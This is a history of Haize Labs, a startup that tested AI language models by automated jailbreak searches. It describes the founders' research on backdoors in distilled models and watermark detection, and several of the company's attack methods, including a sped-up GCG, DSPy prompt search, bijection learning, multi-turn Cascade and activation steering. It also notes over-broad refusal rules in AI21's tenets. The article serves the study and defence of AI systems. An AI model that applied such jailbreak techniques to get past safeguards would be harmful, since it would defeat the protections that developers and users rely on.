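# Haize Labs: Founders, Founding and Company History

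## The founders and their research before the company

Haize Labs was a New York startup that tested AI language models by searching automatically for inputs that made them fail. Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li founded it around the end of 2023. Nichols (2026) reported in *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* that the Toronto holding company Beacon Software bought the startup in September 2026.

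### Robustness, jailbreaks and red-teaming

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a publisher might train a chatbot to discuss its detective novels without revealing the murderer. The chatbot declines to say who did it, but when asked to draft the murderer's letter of apology to the widow, it may sign the letter with the murderer's name. This chatbot has little adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. Red-teaming is attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures, as the publisher would be doing if it hired people to find such requests before readers do. Automated red-teaming uses software for this, which can try thousands of phrasings overnight and build on the ones that came closest to working.

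The weakness comes from training. A neural network converts its input into numbers and performs a long calculation on them. Training adjusts that calculation until it gives the right results on a large set of examples. The network can use any pattern that accompanies the right answer in those examples, including patterns a person would ignore. *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception* (Tang and Ley, 2023), one of Tang's student papers, cites earlier findings that image classifiers rely more on an object's texture than on its shape, and that slightly shifting or rotating a picture can cause errors.

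An attacker exploits those patterns. A modest photograph reaches the network as some 150,000 numbers, and changing each one imperceptibly in the direction that most increases the network's error can change its answer. Words can't be altered by such tiny amounts, so an attacker working with text swaps words, adds odd strings or changes the setting of the request. This can still work because the publisher's chatbot learnt to refuse from a finite set of examples, most of them probably plain questions, and a letter of apology looks like a harmless writing exercise. According to AI Engineer's *Leonard Tang*, a speaker profile from a developers' conference, Tang's central concern is this brittleness, in which an application can pass its existing tests and still behave quite differently when the wording, context or sound of a voice changes slightly.

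### Tang, Li and Liu

Tang studied mathematics and computer science at Harvard. In *Leonard Tang*, a first-person biography for the 2026 eMerge Americas technology conference, Tang describes doing research in those years on adversarial robustness, pitfalls in mathematical reasoning, computational neuroscience, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and language models. Tang writes that much of this work went into the company's technology. Tang also had a place on Stanford's doctoral programme in computer science but never took it up.

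Less information is available about Li and Liu. Li co-wrote one paper with Tang at Harvard, about jokes, which is discussed below. Liu co-wrote none of the papers discussed here, and the only information about Liu's earlier work comes from the company's claims about its founders as a group.

In a 2024 job advertisement, *Research Intern, Fundamental Safety Tooling for LLMs*, Haize Labs said its "founding team" had worked together for quite some time. According to the company, one member had been the first student researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. The team had also co-led research and development at a language-technology startup that had raised its first large round of venture capital, written matchmaking software for more than 50,000 students, and built an educational nonprofit supporting 60 countries. The advertisement doesn't name the people involved,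 and a "founding team" can include early employees. It was also written to recruit, and the figures are the company's own. The claims are best read as a rough picture of a group of people who, as students, had both done research and built and shipped things.

In a September 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Red Teaming o1 Part 1/2*, Tang described how the team came together. He said that "a lot of us" had worked on adversarial attacks and robustness throughout their undergraduate years and had planned to pursue doctorates. Then they looked at the AI systems companies were deploying, saw problems with both long-term safety and everyday reliability, and decided that somebody should test these systems thoroughly. Two colleagues who were not founders joined Tang in the interview, so "a lot of us" does not necessarily include Li and Liu. The paper about jokes is firmer evidence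 that two of the founders had a shared past.

Tang, Cai and colleagues (2022) posted *The Naughtyformer* in November 2022, about a year before the company began. Li is listed third of four authors, all at Harvard, and the name, the Harvard affiliation and the co-authorship with Tang make it all but certain that this is the Li who later co-founded the company. The team collected 92,153 jokes from three Reddit forums, one each for clean, dark and dirty jokes, added 10,710 news articles as non-jokes, and trained several language models to tell the four categories apart. The best model classified 87.69% of the texts correctly. It scored 92.88% on the simpler task of detecting whether a text was offensive, compared with 75.84% for an existing detector built for tweets.

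The new model had an advantage in the second comparison because it had trained on the same forums that supplied the test, and the rival had not. Dark and dirty jokes also make up 82% of the collection, so if the test portion had the same mix, a program that always answered "offensive" would have beaten the tweet detector. The AAAI conference published a version of *The Naughtyformer* as a student abstract, which lists Tang, Cai and Wang but no longer lists Li.

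A model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable is close to what the company would later call a judge, a model that scores another model's output against stated criteria. Automated red-teaming needs a judge because software that tries thousands of attacks must have a way to identify which ones succeeded. But nobody in this experiment was trying to fool the classifier. General-purpose language models can now routinely do this kind of sorting from a written instruction, without a purpose-built training set.

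### Attacks and hidden signals

Tang's most direct work on robustness is a still earlier paper, *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which lists Tang fourth of seven authors, most of them at Berkeley. *PixMix* blends training photographs with fractals and other intricate pictures while keeping the original labels, aiming to improve several kinds of reliability at once. The method worked well against accidental damage. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the average error on blurred, foggy or otherwise corrupted pictures from 50.0% to 30.5%.

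PixMix helped much less against deliberate attack. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255 and had 20 rounds to find the most harmful combination. Ordinary training left an error rate of 96.8% under this attack, and PixMix reduced it to 92.9%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, accuracy under the same attack fell to zero for every method tested. A model can therefore become much more robust to accidental distortions and remain almost defenceless against someone who searches for its weak points, which is a good argument for testing by search. Tang's co-author Andy Zou later helped devise an automatic jailbreak for language models, and Haize Labs built on it. Jailbreaks still worked on commercial models in 2026.

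In March 2023, Tang, Shlomi and Cai studied attacks on knowledge distillation in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. Developers use distillation to get cheaper models by training a small "student" model to copy the outputs of a large "teacher". The three asked whether an attacker could plant a Trojan, or backdoor, in the student while the teacher stayed clean. A Trojan is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input.

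Their trigger was a four-by-four-pixel patch of random dots in the upper left corner of a picture. The higher the probability the teacher gave that a training picture showed a plane, the more solid they made the patch. At 58.83% the patch was visible, and at 0.18% it was barely visible. The student then learnt to match the teacher's outputs on these altered pictures. Because the patch was a simpler signal of "plane" than wings and a fuselage, the student learnt to rely on it. To make the student classify a picture of something else as a plane, the attacker adds a fully solid patch. The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent.

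| Doctored share of training pictures | Patched pictures misread as planes | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on clean planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 72.28 | 85.63 |
| 10 | 63.31 | 71.69 | 84.94 |
| 50 | 87.73 | 70.67 | 68.81 |
| 100 | 99.61 | 51.89 | 0.01 |

The 10% row is the most worrying because the trigger works almost two times in three, while the student's ordinary accuracy drops by about half a point, which few people would notice. At 50% the attack is stronger, but anyone who checked the planes separately would notice a problem. These results come from one set of tiny pictures and one five-layer student, which was far weaker than its teacher (72% against 93%). The trigger also tended to weaken as training went on. A workshop on backdoors at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, gave Tang and colleagues a spotlight for the work.

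Ma and Mitra (2025) later supported the main point in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, finding that poisoned distillation data can backdoor a student model even when the teacher is clean. For language models, the usual concern is a poisoned teacher. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that earlier backdoors mostly fail to pass from teacher to student, but they built a new kind that does. Haize Labs took the habit of attacking models from the founders' research more than the attack itself, because a Trojan needs access to the training data and the company looked for failures in models that others had already trained.

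*Baselines for Identifying Watermarked Large Language Models* appeared two months later and was much closer to that business in method. A watermark in a language model is a faint statistical pattern in the words it produces. In a well-known scheme, a secret key and the last few words determine a share γ of the vocabulary, the "green list", and the software adds a bonus δ to the score of every word on that list before drawing the model's next word. Anyone with the key can count the green words in a text and see that there are more than chance would produce. Tang, Uberti and Shlomi (2023) asked whether an outsider without the key could tell that a model had a watermark.

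One of Tang and colleagues' tests requires only the ability to query the model. They ask it a thousand times for a random number between 1 and 100. Language models don't pick numbers evenly, and a watermark changes how often each number comes up. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these answers and that of a thousand answers from the unmarked model. They tried 16 watermark settings on each of two open models, and 20 of the 32 cases fell below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. In the 12 cases the test missed, the green list covered half or three quarters of the vocabulary, presumably because a bonus for so many words changes little. The test also requires a sample from before the watermark was added, and a routine model update could shift the numbers too.

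Another test uses the scores themselves, which companies often keep hidden. It feeds the model many different openings that all end in the same request for a story. The green list is the same each time because it depends only on the last few words. Averaging the scores over all the openings therefore smooths out their natural variation but not the bonus, so a chart of the averages splits into two humps. On one of the models, this worked from δ = 5 upwards with openings from two text collections, and from δ = 7 upwards with openings from one. A bonus of 5 multiplies a word's odds against an unlisted word by e⁵, about 148, so the test detects only heavy watermarks.

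The remaining test does not work as derived. It sorts the scores and averages the gaps between neighbours, and the paper calculates that a watermark should raise this average by γδ. But the average equals the highest score minus the lowest, divided by n − 1 for a vocabulary of n words, because all the scores in between cancel. A watermark can therefore change it by at most δ/(n − 1), which is tiny when n is in the tens of thousands. The paper reports no experiment on this test.

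A company that wants to test other people's models needs this approach of sending a closed model many inputs and inferring what is inside from the outputs. Research on the watermark question continued without Tang. *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024) describes a method that compares a model's answers to two nearly identical prompts. If changing the secret key alters the answers to both in the same way, the model has a watermark.

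### Polygons

Tang and Ley's paper, from June 2023, is less closely related to the company's work. They adapted a 1987 psychology experiment in which Irving Biederman showed people line drawings of objects with parts of the lines erased. People recognised the objects more easily when the gaps were in the middle of a line than when the corners were missing. Tang and Ley wrote software that erased a chosen share of a regular polygon's outline, either around the corners or around the midpoints of the sides, and produced 1.26 million images. They trained standard image networks on whole polygons, which the networks then recognised more than 99.7% of the time, and tested them on the damaged ones.

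Unlike Biederman's subjects, most of the networks recognised shapes better with missing corners than with gaps in the sides. With 30% of the outline gone, ResNet-18, a common network, averaged about 91% accuracy over six shapes when the corners were missing and about 60% when the sides had gaps. It almost never recognised hexagons with gaps in their sides (0.2%). By 50% damage the two averages were nearly equal, at 43% and 39%, and as the damage grew the networks increasingly gave the same answer for every shape. Prior training on fractals, which PixMix uses, helped with missing corners but hardly at all with gaps in the sides, so it made the network's behaviour less like that of humans.

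The comparison with people is loose. Biederman's subjects saw drawings of 18 objects, for a tenth of a second each in the closest comparison, and no people were tested on the polygons. Recognizing a teapot without its corners is also a different task from recognizing a hexagon without its corners, where one can simply extend the sides until they meet. The networks had never seen a broken outline in training, so part of what Tang and Ley measured may be the effect of unfamiliarity. Why networks rely on cues that people ignore is still an open question. Both the paper and the company deal with how models go wrong on easy inputs, but the paper uses gaps fixed in advance rather than searching for the worst one. It belongs with the computational neuroscience in Tang's list of subjects, and neither that nor the work on mathematical reasoning clearly led to anything Haize Labs later sold.

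## The founding and the public launch, 2023 to June 2024

### When and why the company began

Haize Labs was probably founded within a few weeks of New Year 2024. AI Engineer's company profile, *Haize Labs*, and most other profiles give the year as 2023, while the technology news site The Next Web gives 2024. The earliest post on the company's blog is dated 10 January 2024, so the company existed by then. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities*, an unsigned article that appears to rework The Washington Post's story on the June 2024 launch, puts the founding five months before the launch, in January. In the job advertisement that describes the founding team, Haize Labs said it had started "6 months ago". The advertisement is undated, but it offered an internship from August to December, so the company probably wrote it in the spring or summer of 2024, which also suggests a start around New Year. Tang,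 Li and Liu may have agreed to form the company in late 2023 and begun work in earnest in January, but only an incorporation record would settle the year.

All three had been classmates at Harvard, according to Global Village Space's *Haize Labs*, which retells an interview Tang gave to the technology site VentureBeat in June 2024. In the interview, Tang said that people seemed to be overlooking the research problem of AI reliability and safety amid the hype.

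He gave a sharper reason in *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, a Sherwood News article from autumn 2024. The founders felt that "you could not take the frontier labs at their face value" when these developers of the most advanced models called a model the best and safest. They thought somebody with no conflict of interest had to test the models. At the time, no federal law governed such tests. OpenAI recruited its own outside testers, paid most of them and usually had them sign non-disclosure agreements. The US standards agency NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks, but Tang thought it was far too vague about what people should test.

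Most of the four OpenAI testers whom Sherwood News interviewed thought the company took safety seriously and acted on what testers found. But Tang's argument doesn't depend on bad faith, because a company that grades its own product has a reason to pass it, however conscientious its staff are. Haize Labs' own position is the weaker point. No lab owned the company, but Tang told the same reporter that OpenAI and Anthropic were paying it.

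The founders gave up other options to start Haize Labs. In the job advertisement, the company wrote of "turning down our Stanford PhD offers" without saying who held them. Tang had one, but it is unclear whether Li or Liu did. The advertisement also said that the team had got into Y Combinator and other accelerators "multiple times (and turned down multiple times)". Accelerators, of which Y Combinator is the best known, give young companies money and advice in return for shares. "Turned down" most likely means that the founders declined, though it could also mean that some accelerators rejected them. They may have needed an accelerator less because several technology founders had already invested.

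### Early work in public

The company's first blog post, *Content Moderation APIs are Really, Really Bad*, published on 10 January 2024, criticized other companies' safety products. A moderation API receives text from a developer's software and returns a verdict on whether it is harmful. The post discussed OpenAI's free service, which checks for sexual, hateful and violent content and for text that promotes self-harm, according to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*. Developers can use such a service as a guardrail, a filter that runs beside a deployed model and blocks unwanted inputs or outputs. If the filter is poor, the application has little protection beyond the model's own training.

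Better evidence on these services came later. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services and found that, when moderating hate speech against particular groups, they both missed hateful posts and blocked acceptable ones. For example, a filter can miss an insult that contains no slur and block a post that quotes a slur to object to it. This supports the general complaint, but only for one kind of harmful text. OpenAI replaced its moderation model in September 2024, eight months after the blog post. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the new model as more accurate, especially in languages other than English, and able to check images as well as text. The old model could evidently be improved, but nothing connects the upgrade with Haize Labs' criticism.

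In mid-February the company released the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The leaderboard ranked language models by how well they resisted the kinds of attacks real users might write. Haize Labs said that many attacks in the research literature were "extremely contrived" and that simple, lightweight classifiers could stop most of them. A filter can easily catch a request followed by a string of random symbols, for example, but a polite request with a plausible story attached doesn't stand out. A developer could therefore rank well on contrived attacks by blocking gibberish, even if ordinary-looking attacks still got through.

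*HarmBench*, a broader academic benchmark from the same month, compared 18 red-teaming methods across 33 models and defences, so readers can see whether a model is robust in general or only against certain attacks. On 9 April a Hugging Face user, zhiminy (2024), asked on the leaderboard's page whether there was a paper or report, and the thread shows no reply. The page's file list, Haize Labs' *red-teaming-resistance-benchmark*, records only six changes. Li made the latest about four months after the page went up, and it is one of the few public traces of his technical work at the company. The list doesn't show how often the rankings changed, because the page only displays a table stored elsewhere.

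Three posts in the spring dealt with attack and defence more directly. The first, on 24 March, discussed what a developer should do with a set of successful attacks "provided by Haize Labs or some other party". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta usually trained the model further to refuse the inputs that had fooled it. The post then covered practical ways to prevent harmful output. It also served as an advertisement for Haize Labs, since a developer needs attacks before it can train against them.

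Four days later the company announced that it had made Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a leading attack, 38 times faster. Andy Zou, Tang's co-author on PixMix, and others had published GCG in the summer of 2023. GCG adds a string of text to a request and repeatedly improves the string. At each step it uses the model's internal numbers to estimate which substitutions would make the model more likely to comply, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Haize Labs noted that GCG worked convincingly on the open model Vicuna and partly on Meta's Llama 2. Some of the strings also worked on closed models, whose internal numbers the attacker cannot see. This suggests that different models share weaknesses.

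The main complaint about GCG was that it was slow. At 38 times the speed, an hour's search takes about a minute and a half. This matters to a testing company because every new version of a model needs a new search. But GCG typically produces strings that look like gibberish, so Haize Labs was now speeding up the sort of attack it had called contrived a month earlier. Such attacks can still show a developer how a model behaves at its worst, though they are less useful for predicting what customers will run into.

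The post of 9 April took an approach closer to the leaderboard's idea of realism. It described automated red-teaming as a problem of writing prompts automatically, in which software must search the practically infinite space of language for a prompt that makes the model fail. The company used DSPy, a Stanford framework for building programs out of several language model calls and automatically tuning the instructions for each. Such an attacking program can write in ordinary sentences and learn from the target's answers alone, without access to the target's internal numbers. Haize Labs published the code.

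### How haizing works

"Haizing" was the company's word for its automated stress-testing of AI systems. The software repeatedly generates a varied batch of inputs, sends them to the system and has a judge score each response. It then uses the scores to decide where to search next.

For the publisher whose chatbot must not reveal the murderer, the judge might score each reply from 0 to 10 by how much it gives away. In the first batch, the chatbot refuses to answer a plain question, which scores 0. Asked for a crossword about the plot, it writes one with a slightly suggestive clue, which scores 2. Asked for the murderer's letter of apology to the widow, it leaves the name off this time but signs the letter "the man with the greenhouse key", which scores 6. The software therefore fills most of the next batch with variations on the letter, such as a confession to a priest or a last will, and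 the chatbot writes the name in one of them. A fixed test that counted only replies containing the name would have recorded three passes and stopped.

The publisher can then retrain the chatbot or add a guardrail, and run the loop again. The second run matters because a fix may block apology letters but still let wills through.

Each part of the loop can go wrong. If the first batch is too uniform, the search may try only letters and never find that the chatbot also reveals the murderer in Portuguese. Because the software looks for high scores, it will find replies that the judge wrongly scores as failures as well as real ones, so somebody has to check a sample. A judge that misses real failures does more damage, because it steers the search away from them.

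A search that finds nothing also doesn't prove that a system is safe, since users could type an unlimited number of things. The company's advertising was less careful. Haize Labs told applicants that "we preemptively discover all the ways in which they can fail", and *Build AI Systems You Can Trust* (2025), a later version of its homepage, offered to test a customer's AI "for every edge case". Haizing is valuable even if it doesn't find every failure, because it can find failures that people would miss and find them sooner.

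### The June 2024 launch

In June 2024 the company publicly presented its software as the Haize Suite, with a video of jailbreaks in several types of media. The Washington Post covered the company first. VentureBeat published its interview with Tang on 20 June, according to Best of AI's summary of the article, *Haize Labs is using algorithms to jailbreak leading AI models* (2024).

According to *Unveiling Vulnerabilities*, the Post reported that Haize Labs had tested the video generator Pika, ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and a system that writes computer code. Many of the tools could produce violent or sexual content, explain how to make chemical and biological weapons, or help automate cyberattacks. The company alerted the makers and put examples on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Tang said that looking for such failures by hand is slow and exposes people to traumatising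 material, which was a reason to automate the job. He was more concerned about people misusing AI now than about AI one day taking over the world.

VentureBeat's story was more about the business. Best of AI reports that the company had jailbroken dozens of models and was offering a free trial version to selected applicants. It hoped to attract security chiefs, developers and legal compliance staff. It also took requests from the public for models to jailbreak. According to Global Village Space, Tang told VentureBeat that the team would use its judgement about these requests and refuse any that involved child sexual abuse material or revenge porn. He replied to people who found the work unethical that the company went on the offensive to provide defences, and that the provocative examples showed why developers needed to prevent such output.

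The published examples are weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. Starlog's *Get Haized*, a review of the GitHub collection, describes one in which a model wrote a short program that guesses a password from a list of words. It also describes one in which a model invented a damning exposé of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The attacks worked by changing the style of the request or giving it a respectable setting. Neither result would help a criminal much, and the company called the examples "only mildly provocative so as to limit brain rot".

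Starlog also found no success rates, no account of the algorithms and often no indication of which model had failed. A single example proves that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens or whether one product is safer than another. Starlog's other objection was that the company had published working attacks without fixes, which could help attackers more than defenders. The danger was small for examples this mild, but the objection would be much stronger for the weapons instructions, where the company had good reason to hold back the details.

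The developers mostly responded by hiring the company. In early 2024 many outside researchers feared that AI companies would suspend their accounts or sue them for such testing. Anthropic, however, was already a client at the launch and had Haize Labs testing models before release. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in the coverage that a wider range of organisations should examine what AI systems can do. OpenAI, whose products were among those in the Post's story, paid for tests of its GPT-4o model, Tang told Sherwood News that autumn. OpenAI did not answer the reporter's questions.

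Tang wanted the company to become a "Moody's for AI" that would publish safety ratings for popular models, much as Moody's rates bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, supported the general idea in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities*, arguing that outside testers are more impartial and better at auditing. But borrowers pay Moody's to rate their bonds, and many critics blamed that arrangement for the generous ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Haize Labs would have faced the same temptation to be generous when rating any lab that was also a customer.

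Haizing is also an awkward basis for rating models. The search adapts to each model, so ten failures in one and five in another may only mean that the software searched the first for longer. A fair comparison needs the same amount of searching for every model, or a measure of how much effort it takes to find the first serious failure. The research organisation FAR.AI later took the second approach in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four models, and described the cost as "alarmingly low" for two of them. The closest Haize Labs had come to public ratings by the time of its launch was the February leaderboard.

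## Investors, customers and tests for AI laboratories, 2024 to 2025

### The money

By the summer of 2024 Haize Labs had backing from the founders of Cognition, Hugging Face, Weights and Biases, Nous, Etched, Okta and Replit, and from executives at Stripe, Anduril and Netflix, according to its internship advertisement. Founders normally make such investments personally, so their companies did not necessarily own a share. In a later advertisement, *Software Engineer, Full Stack*, Haize Labs added executives from Google, Databricks and Robinhood but described itself as "backed + advised by" the whole group, so some of them may have given advice without investing. The technology outlet 36Kr put the early angel money, meaning investments by individuals, at $1.05 million, according to Simplify's company profile of Haize Labs.

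A much larger round followed that summer. 36Kr reported on 11 September 2024 that General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, had led the round at a valuation of $100 million. Business Insider reported competing term sheets, including one from the investment firm Coatue. A term sheet is a proposal and usually isn't binding, so the report doesn't show that Coatue became a shareholder.

The reported size of the round comes secondhand from the company. The trade site DevCuration found a $12.5 million seed round led by General Catalyst mentioned in Haize Labs' recruiting materials. PamPam, a map-sharing site, reproduces a LinkedIn text in which the company wrote "backed by GC, $13M", probably the same sum rounded up. SignalBase's *Haize Labs Closes $12.5M Seed Round for AI Trust & Safety* gives the same amount but no investor or date. The amount and lead investor are probably right, since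 a company has little reason to misname its main backer where that backer can read it, but only General Catalyst or a regulatory filing could confirm them.

The valuation is less certain. The login-software company WorkOS also gives $100 million in *Haize Labs: AI Safety Testing* (2025), and says this is "post-money", meaning it includes the new cash. But WorkOS cites no source and calls Tang a Stanford dropout from a Berkeley laboratory, although Tang studied at Harvard and never took up the Stanford place. DevCuration found no verified valuation. If both figures are right, the new investors paid $12.5 million for 12.5% of the company, which is a normal share for a seed round, so the valuation is plausible.

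Haize Labs may have had other investors. Soma Capital and Stage 2 Capital list it on job boards of the kind that venture firms run for their portfolio companies. The recruiting materials also mention AI Grant, a programme that funds young AI companies, so the founders did not turn down every such offer. General Catalyst also invested in Beacon, which eventually bought Haize Labs, leading a $225 million round in June 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*.

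### Customers

Haize Labs' first known customers were mostly AI model developers or their suppliers. The internship advertisement lists Anthropic, AI21 and Scale AI, and later advertisements list OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21. By November 2025, WorkOS was also listing Google Cloud, HackerOne, Deloitte and MongoDB. The LinkedIn text on PamPam claims "insurmountable demand" from signed customers, including Air Canada, Epic Games, and unnamed banks and insurers.

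These lists may mix large contracts with looser relationships. For example, the public evidence of Haize Labs' work with MongoDB, a database company, is a September 2024 blog post about securing applications that answer questions from a firm's own documents. WorkOS writes that contracts for testing models "reportedly" reach several million dollars, but doesn't say who reported it. Haize Labs did not publish its prices or revenue.

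### Tests for OpenAI and Anthropic

Sherwood News named Haize Labs as one of the firms that tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model with a new ability to hold spoken conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes testing in phases. In the fourth, 65 testers tried near-final versions through the voice feature of the iPhone app. OpenAI asked testers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and stress-test the safeguards, especially those for speech. An anonymous tester told Sherwood News that they had tried five or six versions over three months. It is unclear which part of the testing Haize Labs did or what it found.

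OpenAI confirmed the company's part in testing its next major model, o1. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) acknowledges six red-teaming organisations: Haize Labs, Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, METR and Virtue AI. OpenAI adds that taking part is not an endorsement of its plans for releasing the model. From early August to mid-September 2024, according to a copy of the card's red-teaming section, OpenAI gave outside testers versions of the model from different stages of training and asked them to look for risks of any kind. The card reproduces some of Apollo Research's test material, including a scenario and the questions Apollo put to the model afterwards, but the acknowledgement of Haize Labs gives only the company's name.

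OpenAI's test results suggest why it wanted outside attackers. On jailbreaks collected from people, GPT-4o responded safely 86% of the time and o1 94%. On StrongReject, an academic test, OpenAI counted only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each request, and the models scored 22% and 72%. The two tests use different requests, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a model that withstands most attacks can do badly against the most effective ones, which automated search is meant to find.

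The evidence that Anthropic used Haize Labs' red-teaming service is a testimonial on a May 2025 copy of the company's homepage. In it, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's work on adversarial robustness, calls the service "extremely valuable" and says the clear presentation of the results let the team improve its models quickly. Haize Labs chose the testimonial to promote its product, and it doesn't include details of any model or flaw, but it does show that someone responsible for adversarial robustness at Anthropic had used the results. Tang told Sherwood News that Anthropic arranged outside testing "all the time, all the time, all the time".

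### AI21's code of conduct

The project for AI21, which sells language models to businesses, is much better documented. Many of AI21's customers wanted a model that followed their own codes of conduct for staff. AI21's *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI* describes how the company turned four principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, into 60 rules called tenets. Each requires the model to reject a kind of request, such as one for fraudulent content or for text that makes the model appear human.

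Haize Labs did the testing, according to *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, an article by an AI21 developer for the OECD's website. For each tenet, the testers generated 1,000 prompts meant to make the model break it, 60,000 in all. A judge scored each reply from 1, for no violation, to 10, for an extreme one. In the next round of training, AI21 used the good replies as examples to follow and the bad ones, after human review, as examples to avoid. Finally, AI21 wrote a system message, a standing instruction that accompanies every request, to restrain the model further.

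AI21 aimed for an average score of 6 after training and 5 with the system message. The larger of its two Jamba 1.5 models averaged 5.906 and 5.062, and the smaller one 5.449 and 5.070, so both met the first target and narrowly missed the second. On one tenet, both models stayed above 7 even with the message. According to the OECD article, testing continued until no reply scored above 5. That can't describe the published results, because both models averaged above 5 even with the message.

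A score of 5 doesn't always indicate a serious problem. One prompt asked the model, in mock-Elizabethan English, how humans could hope to match its powers. The model answered that it processes data much faster than people but lacks their creativity and intuition. The judge gave this reasonable answer a 5 for violating the tenet against claiming superior capabilities. Another tenet requires the model to reject requests for anything "that could be considered politically divisive", which would include most newspaper columns. A lower average therefore doesn't always mean a better model. AI21 checked that training hadn't lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests.

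AI21 also appears to have calculated the final scores on the same 60,000 prompts it used in training. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle new attacks.

Outsiders can find these faults themselves because AI21 published the tenets, a template for the judge's instructions and the average for each tenet. In its announcement of 9 December 2024, Haize Labs called its platform "instrumental" in making Jamba safe and reliable. AI21's chief AI policy officer, Shanen Boettcher, said in another homepage testimonial that the findings had improved the company's systems. AI21 also made another aligned version of the model, *Jamba 1.5a*, with a different firm, Enkrypt AI.

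### Research from August to December 2024

During the same months Haize Labs also published research. Its August study of "bijection learning", an attack on language models, examined how a model's capabilities affect its safety. Haize Labs said the attack works on models of any size and argued that more powerful models have weaknesses that small ones lack. Some attacks depend on skills that a weak model doesn't have. A capable model can also do more damage once jailbroken, because its harmful answers draw on more knowledge and better reasoning.

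Other results from that year were mixed on whether more capable models are safer. Before AI21 added the system message, the larger Jamba model broke the tenets more often than the smaller one. But o1, which was more capable than GPT-4o, resisted the StrongReject attacks far better. New abilities can create weaknesses even as better safety training fixes known ones, so a developer has to test each new model to learn which effect is larger.

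In September the company worked with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, on whether a tester could find failures without cleverly written prompts. They examined and changed a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. With the publisher's chatbot, a tester might strengthen the internal pattern associated with confessions and see whether the chatbot reveals the murderer's name. Haize Labs presented this as a second way to elicit harmful or unexpected behaviour. Its summary of the work gives no success rate. Some failures found this way may never occur in ordinary use, since customers can't alter a model's activations. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

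Cascade, from October, tested whole conversations. A chatbot that refuses to give out some information when asked directly might still reveal it through a series of smaller questions. Haize Labs pointed out that programmers and office workers already had long sessions with AI systems, so tests of single questions missed much of how people used them. Cascade held such conversations automatically, trying several ways to continue and pursuing the promising ones. Its main reported result, that it outperformed human red-teamers from Scale AI, comes from WorkOS, which gives no figures and doesn't say how much time each side had. The comparison means little without knowing the effort on each side, because software can hold far more conversations than people can.

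### Who pays the tester

Tang told Sherwood News that testers should have no conflict of interest, but Haize Labs took payment from the developers whose models it tested. A laboratory can drop a tester whose findings are inconvenient, much as a bond issuer can leave a credit rating agency whose rating it dislikes.

The comparison works less well for private tests, because a developer that hires attackers wants to hear about failures before its users find them, whereas a bond issuer pays for a good grade. A red-teaming company that reports nothing looks like a waste of money, so if anything it has a reason to exaggerate. The conflict of interest becomes serious when the results are published, because the developer then benefits from a good grade. This would have made the "Moody's for AI" plan harder to carry out honestly than the confidential work. In confidential work, however, the developer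 decides what everyone else learns. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, for example, covered some of the flaws its testers saw.

The usual reply is that outsiders can't test a model properly without the developer's help. Nathan Labenz tested an early GPT-4 for OpenAI that didn't have all the safety features of the final product. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating named AI leaders. Nobody could have learned that from the public version, and the Goodfire work needs even deeper access. The need for access is a good argument for cooperation, but it doesn't show that the developer should also choose the tester, pay for the test and control the report.

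AI21 has said that it hires outside firms for independent evaluation and often runs the same tests itself to compare results. The comparison guards against careless testing, but AI21 still owns both sets of results. Public bodies can test models without being paid by the laboratories. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US standards agency NIST access to new models before release. Labenz expected a truly independent organisation to take over testing eventually.

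In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI said it included their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

A tester with the right to publish its findings could report a flaw that a developer would rather leave out of a system card. But the tester would still depend on the developer for access, so it would have a reason to agree if the developer asked for a narrower test or later publication.

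## From testing models to building agents, and the sale to Beacon, 2025 to 2026

### The platform in 2025

In May 2025 Haize Labs was selling businesses a platform with four parts. Judge let customers set up judges suited to their own applications, Haize searched for failures, Monitor tracked the application in use, and Robustify improved it. On its homepage, the company promised to get customers "out of POCs and into production". A POC, or proof of concept, is a trial version built to see whether an idea works. The pitch suited buyers such as a bank that needs to know whether a promising trial version is good enough for customers, rather than AI laboratories, which want to know what is wrong with a model they will probably release anyway.

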